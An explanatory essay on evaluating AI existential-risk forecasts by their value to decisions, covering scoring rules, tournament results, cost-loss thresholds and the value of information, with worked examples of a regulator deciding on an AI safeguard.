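# Judging AI risk forecasts by their value for decisions

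## Why accuracy cannot settle many AI risk forecasts

An AI risk forecast is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a serious harm by a given date, such as human extinction by 2100. Governments, AI companies and the foundations that fund safety research rely on such estimates when they decide how cautious to be, even if they never write them down. The estimates come from surveys of AI researchers, models that extrapolate trends in computing, and forecasting tournaments, where participants give probabilities for a set of questions and the organisers score them as the answers become known.

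The largest tournament on threats to humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, took place in 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons or superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments). The average estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 6% among the specialists and 1% among the superforecasters (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Four months of discussion changed neither group's estimates much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

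People usually settle a disagreement between forecasters by waiting to see who was right. For many questions about AI risk, nobody can find out before a decision is due, and for some, nobody ever can. Whoever has to act on the forecasts needs another way to judge them.

### Measuring accuracy

A single probability forecast cannot turn out right or wrong unless it is 0% or 100%. Things with a 30% chance happen often enough that one such event does not show the forecast was wrong. Judging accuracy therefore requires many resolved questions, meaning questions whose outcomes are known so that the forecasts can be scored.

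With enough of these, judges can check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 10%, about 10% happen. Calibration alone is cheap, though. In a city where it rains on half the days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone planning a picnic. A useful forecaster must also tell likely cases from unlikely ones. (Meteorologists call this ability "resolution", which has nothing to do with questions resolving.)

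Two common scores depend on both abilities:

Brier score = (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not

Logarithmic score = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

A lower score is better on each. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

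Ana and Ben forecast the chance of rain on ten days, and it rains on five of them. Ana says 50% every day. Ben says 80% on five days, four of which are rainy, and 20% on the other five, one of which is rainy. Both are perfectly calibrated. Ana's Brier score is 0.25 every day. Ben's is 0.04 on the eight days when his forecast was on the right side of 50% and 0.64 on the other two, for an average of 0.16. Their average logarithmic scores are 0.69 for Ana and 0.50 for Ben. Lower scores are better, so Ben does better on both measures, entirely because he can tell rainy days from dry ones.

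The choice of scoring rule starts to matter at extreme probabilities. Suppose Ana gives an event a 1% chance, Ben gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, although Ben thought the event ten times less likely. Their logarithmic scores are further apart, at 4.6 and 6.9. If Ben had said 0%, his Brier score would be 1, a bad score he could recover from, but his logarithmic score would be infinite and no later success could lower his average. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends logarithmic scoring for existential risks partly for this reason.

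Meteorologists learned early that a crude measure of accuracy can mislead when the event is rare. In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of his tornado forecasts, 96.6% of which had been correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who had said "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been correct 98.2% of the time (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*). The Brier score has the same problem, since a forecast of 0% every time would have earned an average of 0.018, close to perfect. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather and climate scientists, warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it becomes to score well without any skill.

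### Three ways for a forecast to be good

Finley had predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes. The forecaster who always said no would have missed all 51, and people in the path of a tornado would surely have preferred Finley. In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who wrote that history, had already distinguished three ways a forecast can be good: consistency, quality and value. Consistency is how closely a forecast matches what the forecaster believes. Quality is how closely forecasts match what then happens, which Brier and logarithmic scores measure. Value is the benefit that decision makers get from using the forecasts.

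Forecasts can lack consistency, meaning a match with what the forecaster believes, because forecasters have reasons to shade their numbers. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research says deliberate overforecasting may be justified where a missed event would have serious consequences, such as fog at an airport. Karger and colleagues reject this practice for existential risks. They argue that if policymakers ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should educate them rather than inflate the forecast, because forecasters who inflate their numbers would lose credibility. Outsiders can rarely tell who has shaded a number. Brooks and Doswell (1996) tried a range of ways to describe weather forecasts and observations, but concluded that they could not assess the consistency of their forecasts.

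When a probability is very small, a forecaster may have no settled belief to report. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, cites an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included example odds of other unlikely events. Ezra Karger, who helped run the 2022 tournament, told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

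A forecast's value to its users can be much lower or higher than its quality suggests. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value, because nobody there was going to plan for rain. A model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores poorly on most standard measures, yet it may still be very useful to the person writing the public forecast. Murphy adds that when quality is treated as a single quantity, its relationship to value is nonlinear and may not be monotonic. A forecaster can therefore improve on one measure of accuracy and leave the user no better off, or worse off.

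Weather offices can keep checking both the quality and the value of their forecasts, because they can compare a forecast for tomorrow with the actual weather a day later. For many AI risk forecasts, there is no such check on quality.

### Questions that do not resolve in time

The most obvious obstacle is how long many forecasts take to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes in 2025. The next batch resolves in 2030. The questions about extinction by 2100 will stay open for the rest of the century, and a government that waits for them is choosing not to act in the meantime. Karger and colleagues describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because the questions that judges can score soon are of debatable relevance,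 while those that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve.

There is little evidence on how well anyone forecasts so far ahead. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. It also cites a later study in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead reached a Brier score of 0.07 (lower is better). The second result is encouraging, but it concerns slow-moving features of world politics, and a low score is easy to get when little changes.

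Accuracy scores are also biased on extinction questions, because anyone alive in 2100 to score the question will score it "no". A forecaster who says 0% therefore gets a perfect score in every future where the question is scored, however large the risk was, and a forecaster who correctly predicts extinction gains nothing. Sempere notes the same distortion for very good outcomes, since a prize for correctly predicting unimaginable wealth would be worth little to people who already had it. Forecasts of lesser catastrophes, such as one that kills 5% of the population, could still be scored by survivors, but too late to help the people who wanted to prevent them.

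Accuracy is also hard to judge when a forecast uses terms that have no agreed definition. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of what people can do). "Existential risk" may mean extinction or the loss of most of humanity's potential, and the second meaning requires somebody to say what that potential was. Forecasts can change greatly with the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, gives an example from the 2023 round of the survey by Grace and colleagues. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to deploy the machines, it was 2116. The organisers of the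 2022 tournament avoided the problem on one question by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. That question will resolve, but the answer depends on Bostrom's judgement as well as on progress in AI.

Even a precisely worded forecast cannot be checked if it assumes a course of action that nobody takes. Suppose forecasters put the chance of some disaster at 20%, a government responds by imposing safeguards, and the disaster does not happen. The warning may have worked, or it may have been wrong all along. Forecasters could instead estimate the probability if nobody takes any measures, but Sempere observes that this question cannot resolve once somebody does. Estimates of what a rejected policy would have achieved have the same problem. Karger and colleagues accept that no outcome will ever settle them, and propose scoring forecasters against their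 peers instead. Forecasts can also make the predicted outcome more likely. Sarma and colleagues point out that predictions of rapid AI progress attract money and talent, which may bring that progress forward.

### What a short-run record can show

Forecasters' scores on questions that resolve are some guide to whom to trust on questions that do not. Someone who does badly on next year's questions gives us no reason to trust their forecasts for 2100. A good score is weaker evidence of long-range accuracy than it looks, mainly because of arithmetic.

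If events of some kind happen at a true rate r, and the questions are independent, the chance that n questions produce no event is (1 − r)ⁿ. The table below gives this chance for 38 questions and for 100. The tournament had 38 questions with known outcomes, and the table treats them as if they had all concerned rare events.

| True rate of the event | Chance of no event in 38 questions | Chance of no event in 100 questions | Questions needed for a 95% chance of at least one event |
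|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 68% | 37% | 299 |
| 3% | 31% | 5% | 99 |

A forecaster who says 1% on a hundred such questions may see none of the events happen. If 1% was correct, this would happen 37% of the time. If the true rate was 3%, three times the forecast, it would still happen 5% of the time. The record is therefore some evidence against 3%, but it is almost no help in distinguishing 1% from 0.1%, and that tenfold difference could easily decide whether a safety programme is worth its cost. Real AI questions are also less informative than the table suggests because they are not independent. One surprise in the underlying technology can decide a dozen of them at once.

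Forecasters who ignore rare dangers can look accurate for a long time. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance. If that chance is annual, the catastrophe takes 50 years to arrive on average. Until it does, people who say roughly 0% have a better record than people who say 2%. Even afterwards, the people who said 2% may be only slightly ahead on Brier scores, where lower is better. Over 50 years with one catastrophe, a forecaster who says 2% every year averages 0.0196, and one who says 0% averages 0.0200. The logarithmic score gives the 0% forecaster an infinite penalty, but only in the year of the catastrophe.

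In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. Superforecasters and specialists had nearly identical accuracy. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Short-run skill may still matter for long-run judgement, but the most accurate forecasters' extinction estimates were spread across the range, so selecting those forecasters would not identify the right estimate.

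The resolved AI questions are more suggestive. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and specialists 8.6%. One surprise of that size proves little, since if a calibrated forecaster gives fifty events a 2.3% chance each, about one should happen. But both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters by more, which is a reason to give less weight to their short-range forecasts of AI capability. It is much less clear how far these errors should raise anyone's estimate of extinction risk, because a forecaster may be wrong about how soon AI will master olympiad problems but right about how societies handle dangerous technology.

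Sarma and colleagues argue that calibration on short-term, well-specified questions does not guarantee calibration on long-term, vague ones. There is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge of the technology relative to superforecasters' knowledge of forecasting.

A foundation deciding this year whether to pay for a safety programme may have risk estimates of 1% and 6% from two groups with equally good records, and no prospect of an outcome that would show which to believe. It may not need to know. If the programme is worth paying for at 1%, it is also worth paying for at 6%, so the disagreement does not affect the grant. If the programme is worth its cost only above 3%, the decision depends on which estimate the foundation accepts. How should it judge the forecasts when it has to decide before the outcome is known?

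## Calculating what a forecast is worth to a decision

A decision-maker can calculate a forecast's value before the outcome is known by working out their best choice with and without the forecast, then comparing how well they expect to do in each case. The difference is the forecast's decision value. If they would make the same choice whatever the forecaster said, the decision value is zero, however accurate the forecaster is.

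The calculation has four steps:

1. Name the decision maker and the options.
2. Put a loss on every combination of option and outcome.
3. Find the decision threshold, the probability at which the better choice changes from one option to another.
4. Compare the expected loss without the forecast to the expected loss with it.

### Finding the decision threshold

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to require a safeguard on a new AI model. The safeguard costs 2, in millions of dollars. If the model is dangerous, criminals will use it to do damage worth 100, and the safeguard would halve that damage. If the model is safe, there will be no damage either way. (The figures are invented.)

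| | Loss if the model is dangerous | Loss if the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Require the safeguard | 2 + 50 = 52 | 2 |
| Do not require it | 100 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected losses are:

With the safeguard: 2 + 50p

Without the safeguard: 100p

The two are equal when p is 4%. In general, a safeguard that costs C and averts a share a of a loss L saves p × a × L on average, so it is worth having when that saving exceeds C. This gives the threshold:

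Decision threshold = C / (a × L) = 2 / (0.5 × 100) = 4%

The regulator's best estimate is that 3% of models like this one are dangerous. At that rate, the expected loss is 3.5 with the safeguard and 3 without it, so the better choice is not to require it. An adviser who raises the estimate to 5% changes the decision, but one who cuts it to 0.1% does not, even though the cut is a bold claim about the world.

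The threshold also helps when forecasters disagree. If one group puts the danger at 1% and another at 6%, as in the 2022 tournament, the choice depends on which group the regulator believes, but the average loss from believing the wrong one is modest. Requiring the safeguard when the true figure is 1% loses 1.5 on average, and omitting it when the true figure is 6% loses 1. If the regulator thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right, it is worth spending up to 0.5 to find out which one is.

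Meteorologists use a simpler version of this calculation, the cost-loss model, in which protection averts the whole loss and the threshold is therefore C/L. In *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Richardson traces the model to work by Ångström in 1922 and lists ratios that researchers have estimated for real users, including 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. All of these users should protect themselves even when the event is unlikely, as long as its probability exceeds their ratio. They therefore need a probability, not just a forecast of whether frost is more likely than not.

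Who makes the decision can matter as much as the probability. The regulator counts everyone's losses, but if the company that built the model would bear only 20 of the 100 in damage, the company's threshold is 2 / (0.5 × 20), or 20%. The company and the regulator could agree that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and still disagree about whether to use the safeguard. More forecasting would not resolve this disagreement, because it comes from the different losses they count.

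### The value of knowing for certain

No information can be worth more to the regulator than certainty about whether the model is dangerous. The regulator would then require the safeguard only if the model was dangerous, and the expected loss would be 3% of 52, or 1.56. Without that certainty the expected loss is 3, so perfect information is worth 1.44.

This figure is useful because it is an upper limit and is easy to calculate. If someone offers to study the model's dangers for a fee of 1.5, the regulator can refuse without asking how good the study is.

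The method came from statisticians and engineers who wanted to know when to gather more data before a decision. Raiffa and Schlaifer gave the general treatment in *Applied statistical decision theory* (1961). The foreword describes an effort to apply utility and subjective probability to "the economic analysis of typical sampling problems", such as whether a sample is worth its cost, and one chapter covers opportunity loss and the value of information. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard asked how much a company bidding for a contract should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest rival bid. The answer depends on the money at stake, the company's options and how uncertain it is, so it can't be calculated from a measure of uncertainty alone, such as information in bits.

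Real information is rarely perfect, and the formula for imperfect information has to allow for several possible findings:

Value of information = lowest expected loss without the information − average, over the possible findings, of the lowest expected loss given each finding

*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) states the same rule in terms of gains, for any set of options and any kind of signal. The decision maker updates on each possible signal, picks the best action for it and averages the payoffs. The signal's value is that average minus the expected payoff of the best action chosen on the prior probability alone. This value cannot be negative for someone who knows how reliable the signal is, because they can ignore it.

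### The value of an imperfect test

Suppose the regulator can test the model before deciding. The test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The example uses 1,000 models, 30 of them dangerous.

The test flags 24 of the 30 dangerous models and 97 of the 970 safe ones, so a flagged model has a 19.8% chance (24 in 121) of being dangerous. It clears the other 879 models, six of which are dangerous, so a cleared model has a 0.7% chance of being dangerous. Since 19.8% is above the 4% threshold and 0.7% is below it, the regulator should require the safeguard on flagged models only.

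Safeguards on 121 models cost 242. The 24 dangerous models among them still do 50 of damage each, or 1,200 in total. The six dangerous models that the test missed do 100 each, or 600 in total. The total loss is 2,042, or about 2.04 per model. Without the test, the expected loss was 3 per model, so the test is worth about 0.96 per model, two thirds as much as perfect information.

The test is valuable even though four out of five flags are false alarms, because a false alarm costs the regulator 2, while a correct flag saves 48 after subtracting the cost of the safeguard.

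If the safeguard cost 20 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 40%. A flagged model would still have only a 19.8% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator would leave out the safeguard whether or not the test flagged the model. The test would therefore be worth nothing, even though its accuracy had not changed. But perfect information would be worth 0.9, so a better test might be worth buying.

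Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives a condition that saves most of this arithmetic. Where the best choice without a warning is not to act, acting on warnings lowers expected loss only if:

hit rate / false-alarm rate > odds at the decision threshold / odds before the warning

The hit rate is the share of dangerous cases that get a warning, the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that get one, and the odds are p / (1 − p). For the regulator's test, the left side is 80% / 10%, or 8. The right side is 1.35 when the safeguard costs 2, so the test easily meets the condition, but it rises to 21.6 when the safeguard costs 20, and the test then falls far short.

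The condition also shows how wrong the regulator could be about the test's accuracy. At the lower price, the test would still be worth something even if it flagged 59% of safe models, or if it caught only 14% of dangerous ones. This is reassuring because, when dangers are rare, there are few real cases for checking a test's accuracy.

The test's value also depends on the starting probability. It is highest, at 1.34, when the regulator starts at exactly 4% and has no reason to prefer either option. The regulator can skip the test if the starting probability is below about 0.5%, because a flag would not raise it past the threshold, or above about 16%, because a clean result would not bring it down far enough.

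These figures all assume that the regulator knows how reliable the test is and responds correctly. Real users learn this from experience, often badly. *What is the true value of forecasts?* models users who learn by reinforcement, repeating what has worked before, and finds that they get less value than the standard calculation implies. The shortfall is greatest for forecasts of intermediate skill and users with intermediate cost-loss ratios. For example, an official who has seen four false alarms in a row might ignore the fifth alarm. The calculated value is better read as what the test could be worth to a careful user.

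### Why the more accurate forecast can be worth less

A forecaster who says 3% for every model is perfectly calibrated but useless to the regulator, who already knows the base rate. Even a forecaster who can tell riskier models from safer ones adds nothing if every forecast stays below 4%.

Weather researchers make this comparison with a measure called relative economic value. It divides the saving from a forecast by the saving from perfect information, with both savings measured against the best policy for someone who knows only the base rate. A perfect forecast scores 1, the best base-rate policy scores 0, and a forecast that leaves its users worse off than under that policy has a negative score. The regulator's test scores 0.67. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) uses this scale to test forecasts of extreme rain over the next six hours.

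Researchers who evaluate AI forecasters use a similar baseline for accuracy. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) scores language models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It compares their Brier scores with that of a base-rate forecast, because a low score alone does not show how much a model has learned about a particular question.

A forecast can be more accurate than the base rate without being worth more to the decision. Suppose the regulator can choose between the test described above and a narrower one, which catches 40% of dangerous models but never flags a safe one. A model that the narrow test flags is certainly dangerous, and one that it clears has a 1.8% chance of being dangerous. The table assumes that each forecaster reports the correct probability given what they know. Lower scores and higher values are better.

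| Source of the forecast | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score | Value if the safeguard costs 2 | Value if the safeguard costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (3% every time) | 0.029 | 0.135 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad test (catches 80%, flags 10% of safe models) | 0.025 | 0.096 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Narrow test (catches 40%, flags no safe models) | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Perfect information | 0 | 0 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

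The narrow test is more accurate on both scores, but with the cheap safeguard the regulator should prefer the broad test, because missing a dangerous model is far worse than a false alarm. With the expensive safeguard, only the narrow test is worth using. This regulator has only one threshold, whereas the Brier score in effect averages over users with every possible threshold.

*On the Nature of the Nonexistence of Ordinal Relationships* finds the same reversal for an orchard owner with three possible actions against frosts and freezes, for whom a more accurate forecast can be worth less. In *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, Doswell and Brooks (1998) imagine a weather service that is always wrong. A sensible user would do very well by preparing for the opposite of every forecast. Such a service is unlikely to exist, but milder versions are common, and Richardson notes that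 users can generally correct for a forecaster's bias by relabelling the probabilities. To do this they need a track record, which forecasts of human extinction lack.

Prediction markets provide a test with real outcomes. A contract pays $1 if an event happens, so its price is a decision threshold. Ignoring fees, a bettor should buy if the event's probability is above the price. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give an example in which the true probability is 60% and the price is 50 cents. A forecaster who says 90% is further from the truth than the market is, but is still right to bet on the event, which returns an average of $1.20 per dollar. A forecaster who says 45% is half as far from the truth as the first, but bets against the event and gets back an average of 80 cents per dollar.

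The results with real questions are less clear. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared language models on 1,367 events. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184, about the same as the market's 0.187, yet bets based on its forecasts returned only 94 cents on the dollar. Among the five models the paper highlights, Claude Sonnet 4 came third on Brier score, first on calibration and second on returns. The margins of error overlap, so the order of the models is weak evidence.

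Gu and colleagues used 94,453 forecasts by 18 newer models to simulate bets. With one set of instructions, GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the market but still made a return of 16.8% (margin of error 2.3% to 33.3%). It profited because its bets won often enough when it disagreed strongly with the market. The simulated bets did not move the market price, so a real bettor might have earned less.

Gu and colleagues also proved that a forecaster who beats the market on any strictly proper scoring rule (one on which only the honest report gets the best expected score) can size bets to make an expected profit, provided the market is liquid enough. Common betting rules can waste the same advantage. Accuracy is worth having, but someone has to turn it into the right action. A regulator who can only choose whether to require a safeguard has far less freedom to do that than a bettor who can choose any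 stake.

### When people dispute the losses

Readers may fairly ask where the loss of 100 in the regulator's calculation came from. People disagree about how to value a death, let alone the end of humanity, and some object to trying. Weather researchers have often avoided the question. Doswell and Brooks, for example, consider only economic value and say they are not prepared to consider how society values human life. That is reasonable for a study of crop losses, but a study of AI risk has to consider the value of human life because most of the potential loss is loss of life.

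The regulator can partly avoid this problem by calculating how large the loss would have to be to justify the safeguard. At a 3% chance of danger, the loss would have to be at least 2 / (0.5 × 0.03), or about 133. People who could never agree on the exact loss from a catastrophe may readily agree that it is above 133, or below it. If they do, they can decide on the safeguard without settling the exact figure.

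A sensitivity analysis extends this to several inputs at once. The table holds the safeguard's cost at 2 and the starting probability at 3%, and varies the size of the loss and the share of it that the safeguard averts. Each cell gives the decision threshold, then the value of the broad test.

| Loss if the model is dangerous | Safeguard averts 10% | Safeguard averts 50% | Safeguard averts 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
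| 50 | 40%; test worth 0 | 8%; test worth 0.36 | 4.4%; test worth 0.84 |
| 100 | 20%; test worth 0 | 4%; test worth 0.96 | 2.2%; test worth 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 2%; test worth 1.16 | 0.4%; test worth 0 | 0.2%; test worth 0 |

The test is worth nothing in four of the nine cells. In the two with thresholds of 20% and 40%, the safeguard does too little good to be worth requiring even on a flagged model. In the two with thresholds of 0.4% and 0.2%, the loss is so large that the regulator should require the safeguard even on a model that the test has cleared. In the other five cells the test helps, and its value does not vary wildly. The table also shows that the share averted matters just as much as the size of the loss. People who argue about how bad an AI catastrophe would be might learn more from asking how much of it a given safeguard would prevent.

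Weather researchers routinely report a forecast's value over a range of cost-loss ratios. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) does so for forecasts of unusually warm temperatures one day ahead. A single forecast has value only to users with ratios between 0.06 and 0.56. An ensemble, a set of forecasts in which researchers count how many predict the event, has value for ratios from 0.01 to 0.71. A user who knows only that their ratio is between 0.02 and 0.5 can choose the ensemble without estimating it more precisely.

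This approach doesn't help someone who does not know which part of the range applies to them. *Beyond skill scores* (2020), a study of month-ahead energy forecasts in France, points out that researchers normally present a range of ratios without saying which is realistic for a given use. In the French case, the ratio was quite high compared to the one at which the forecasts were most valuable, and their actual value was modest. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, focuses on ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 for severe weather, citing earlier examples of real users. Nobody has a comparable list of examples for AI safeguards. An analyst who reports thresholds from 0.2% to 40% is being honest, but the regulator still has to work out which threshold applies.

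Another complaint is that expected loss treats one loss of 100 as no worse than a hundred losses of 1, when many people would pay extra to avoid the single large one. Richardson replaces money with utility, a scale on which a large loss can count for more than its size in dollars, and runs the same calculation. Stephenson instead tries to limit the total loss over a run of forecasts in the worst cases. For a hazard that occurs on one day in 30 and costs a tenth of the loss to guard against, a false-alarm rate of 8% gives the lowest expected loss. To limit extreme losses, the user should accept a rate of 23%. A regulator who cares most about avoiding disaster should therefore accept many more false alarms than one who minimises expected loss. However, Stephenson's figures come from 30 independent forecasts, and a civilisation cannot make 30 independent attempts to avoid extinction.

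### When the stakes are extreme

If the loss is human extinction, some people count all the future generations who would never live, which may make the loss so large that it outweighs everything else in the calculation. Suppose the regulator raises the loss from 100 to 1 million. The threshold falls to 0.0004%, or four in a million. Forecasts of 0.01%, 1% and 6% now all lead to the same choice. The test is also worth nothing, because even a model it clears has a risk far above the threshold. The larger loss makes the forecasts less valuable for this decision, because almost no plausible forecast could change it.

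Sometimes that is the right conclusion. If a cheap safeguard would halve the chance of a vast catastrophe, the regulator should require it and stop commissioning forecasts to help it decide. But the same arithmetic supports nearly any precaution against nearly any disaster. With a loss of 1 million and a 3% chance of danger, a safeguard that costs 2 needs to avert only about one part in 15,000 of the expected loss. No experiment could detect an effect that small. Nor could anyone rule out that the safeguard would increase the expected loss by a similar amount, for instance by driving a few users to a less careful company's model. The regulator's choice would then depend on whether a tiny, unmeasurable effect was positive or negative, and the apparent precision of the calculation would not help it choose.

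With a fixed budget, a regulator can choose between safeguards against the same catastrophe without knowing how large the loss would be. If it has 2 to spend, it can pick the set of safeguards costing no more than 2 that averts the largest share of the loss. The size of the loss is the same for every set, so it cancels out. This method does not tell the regulator how big the budget should be, or how to divide money between AI safety and, say, malaria, where the losses differ and do not cancel.

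The regulator could also cap the loss, or repeat the calculation with several caps. Stephenson's analysis of increasingly rare events likewise assumes that the loss is bounded. For storm damage, the value of the property in the storm's path limits the loss. For extinction, the cap is a moral judgement about how much future people count. Sensitivity analysis can show that the regulator's decision depends on this judgement, but it can't show which judgement is right.

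Very low thresholds also require more precision than forecasters can provide. In the experiment cited by Grace and colleagues, people's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. That variation may not matter to a regulator with a threshold of 4% if all the answers are well below it, but a regulator with a threshold of four in a million could get answers on both sides of it from the same people.

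## Choosing a scoring rule that fits the decision

When the safeguard is cheap, the regulator should prefer the broad test, even though the narrow test has better Brier and logarithmic scores. One remedy is to score forecasters by the losses of the people who use their forecasts. This resembles ordinary scoring, because every proper scoring rule already adds up the losses of some set of imaginary users, and the choice of rule determines which users those are.

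### Turning a decision into a score

Suppose the regulator follows a forecaster's advice and later learns whether the model was dangerous. It can then calculate its regret, the difference between its result and that of the best option in hindsight. As before, the regret is 2 for a needless safeguard and 48 for leaving the safeguard off a dangerous model.

| | Regret if the model is dangerous | Regret if the model is safe |
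|---|---|---|
| Forecast above 4% (safeguard required) | 0 | 2 |
| Forecast below 4% (no safeguard) | 48 | 0 |

If the regulator charges the forecaster these amounts as penalties, the penalties form a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who believes the danger is 10% expects a penalty of 1.8 for any forecast above 4% and 4.8 for any forecast below it, so honestly reporting 10% minimizes the expected penalty.

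*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) gives a short proof that almost any decision can be turned into a scoring rule under which forecasters cannot expect to do better by misreporting their beliefs. The rule scores each forecast by the loss from the option that would be best if the forecast were correct. A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects the lowest loss from the option that is best at q, and reporting q makes the user choose that option. Any other report leads the user either to the same option or to one the forecaster expects to be no better.

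The regulator's rule is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives forecasts of 5% and 90% the same penalty. The tie doesn't matter for this regulator, which would act the same way on either forecast.

### Turning a score into a decision

A scoring rule can also be treated formally as a decision problem in which each possible forecast is an option and its score is the loss. A 1971 construction by the statistician Leonard Savage shows more clearly what kind of decision a score represents.

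The regulator expects to lose 2 + 50p with the safeguard and 100p without it. On a graph with p along the bottom, these are two straight lines that cross at 4%. The regulator chooses the option with the lower expected loss, so its lowest achievable loss is a line with one bend, at 4%. A third option, such as delaying the model's release, would add another line and perhaps another bend. A user with a continuous range of options, such as a company that can spend any amount on safeguards, may have a smooth curve that bends downwards throughout.

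Savage showed that, apart from some technical exceptions, every curve of this kind gives a proper scoring rule and every proper scoring rule comes from one. The penalties for a forecast p come from the straight line that just touches the curve at p. The line's height at probability 0 is the penalty if the event does not happen, and its height at probability 1 is the penalty if it does. The curve for the Brier score is p(1 − p). The line that touches it at 20% has a height of 0.04 at probability 0 and 0.64 at probability 1, the Brier scores Ben received for his 20% forecasts on dry and rainy days.

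### Adding up the users

A smooth curve is in effect many tiny bends, and each bend corresponds to a two-option decision like the regulator's. Mark Schervish, another statistician, used this idea in 1989 to write proper scoring rules as weighted sums over decision thresholds.

The sum needs a standard user for each threshold t. In the cost-loss model, this is someone who can pay t to avert a loss of 1. Their regret is t if they protect themselves needlessly, 1 − t if they fail to protect themselves when the event happens, and 0 otherwise. Then:

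Score = ∫ w(t) × (regret of the user with threshold t) dt, from t = 0 to t = 1

The weight w(t) says how much that user counts. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, give the weights for the two common scores, which on this scale are:

Brier score: w(t) = 2 for every threshold

Logarithmic score: w(t) = 1 / (t(1 − t))

We can check the Brier weights using a forecast of p for an event that does not happen. Everyone with a threshold t below p has wasted t. Each threshold has a weight of 2, and integrating 2t from 0 to p gives p², which is the Brier score for a non-event.

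The Brier score therefore weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score gives a weight of 4 to a threshold of 50%, about 11 to one of 10%, 101 to one of 1% and 1,001 to one of 0.1%. The weights rise in the same way for thresholds close to 100%. The rising weights near 0% are why a wrong forecast of 0% receives an infinite penalty.

Whether those extreme thresholds deserve so much weight is a value judgement. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who complained that the logarithmic score makes it "an unforgivable sin" to describe an extremely improbable event as impossible. His complaint seems fair for most forecasts but less convincing for extinction. A regulator might have a threshold of four in a million, and a forecast of 0% could lead it to skip a safeguard it needed. But people struggle to give consistent probabilities that small, so putting heavy weight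 on tiny thresholds may mostly reward forecasters for how they guess the number of zeros after the decimal point.

### When the two scores disagree

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.25% and another puts it at 16.8%. Some real disagreements about AI risk are at least this wide. Which forecast is better depends on the true chance. The table shows the average score each would earn over many such cases. Lower scores are better.

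| True chance | Brier score, 0.25% forecast | Brier score, 16.8% forecast | Logarithmic score, 0.25% forecast | Logarithmic score, 16.8% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 6% | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.60 | 0.34 |

Both scores favour the lower forecast if the true chance is 2% and the higher one if it is 10%. At 6%, the Brier score favours the lower forecast and the logarithmic score favours the higher one, because the Brier score switches to the higher forecast at about 8.5% and the logarithmic score switches at about 4.1%.

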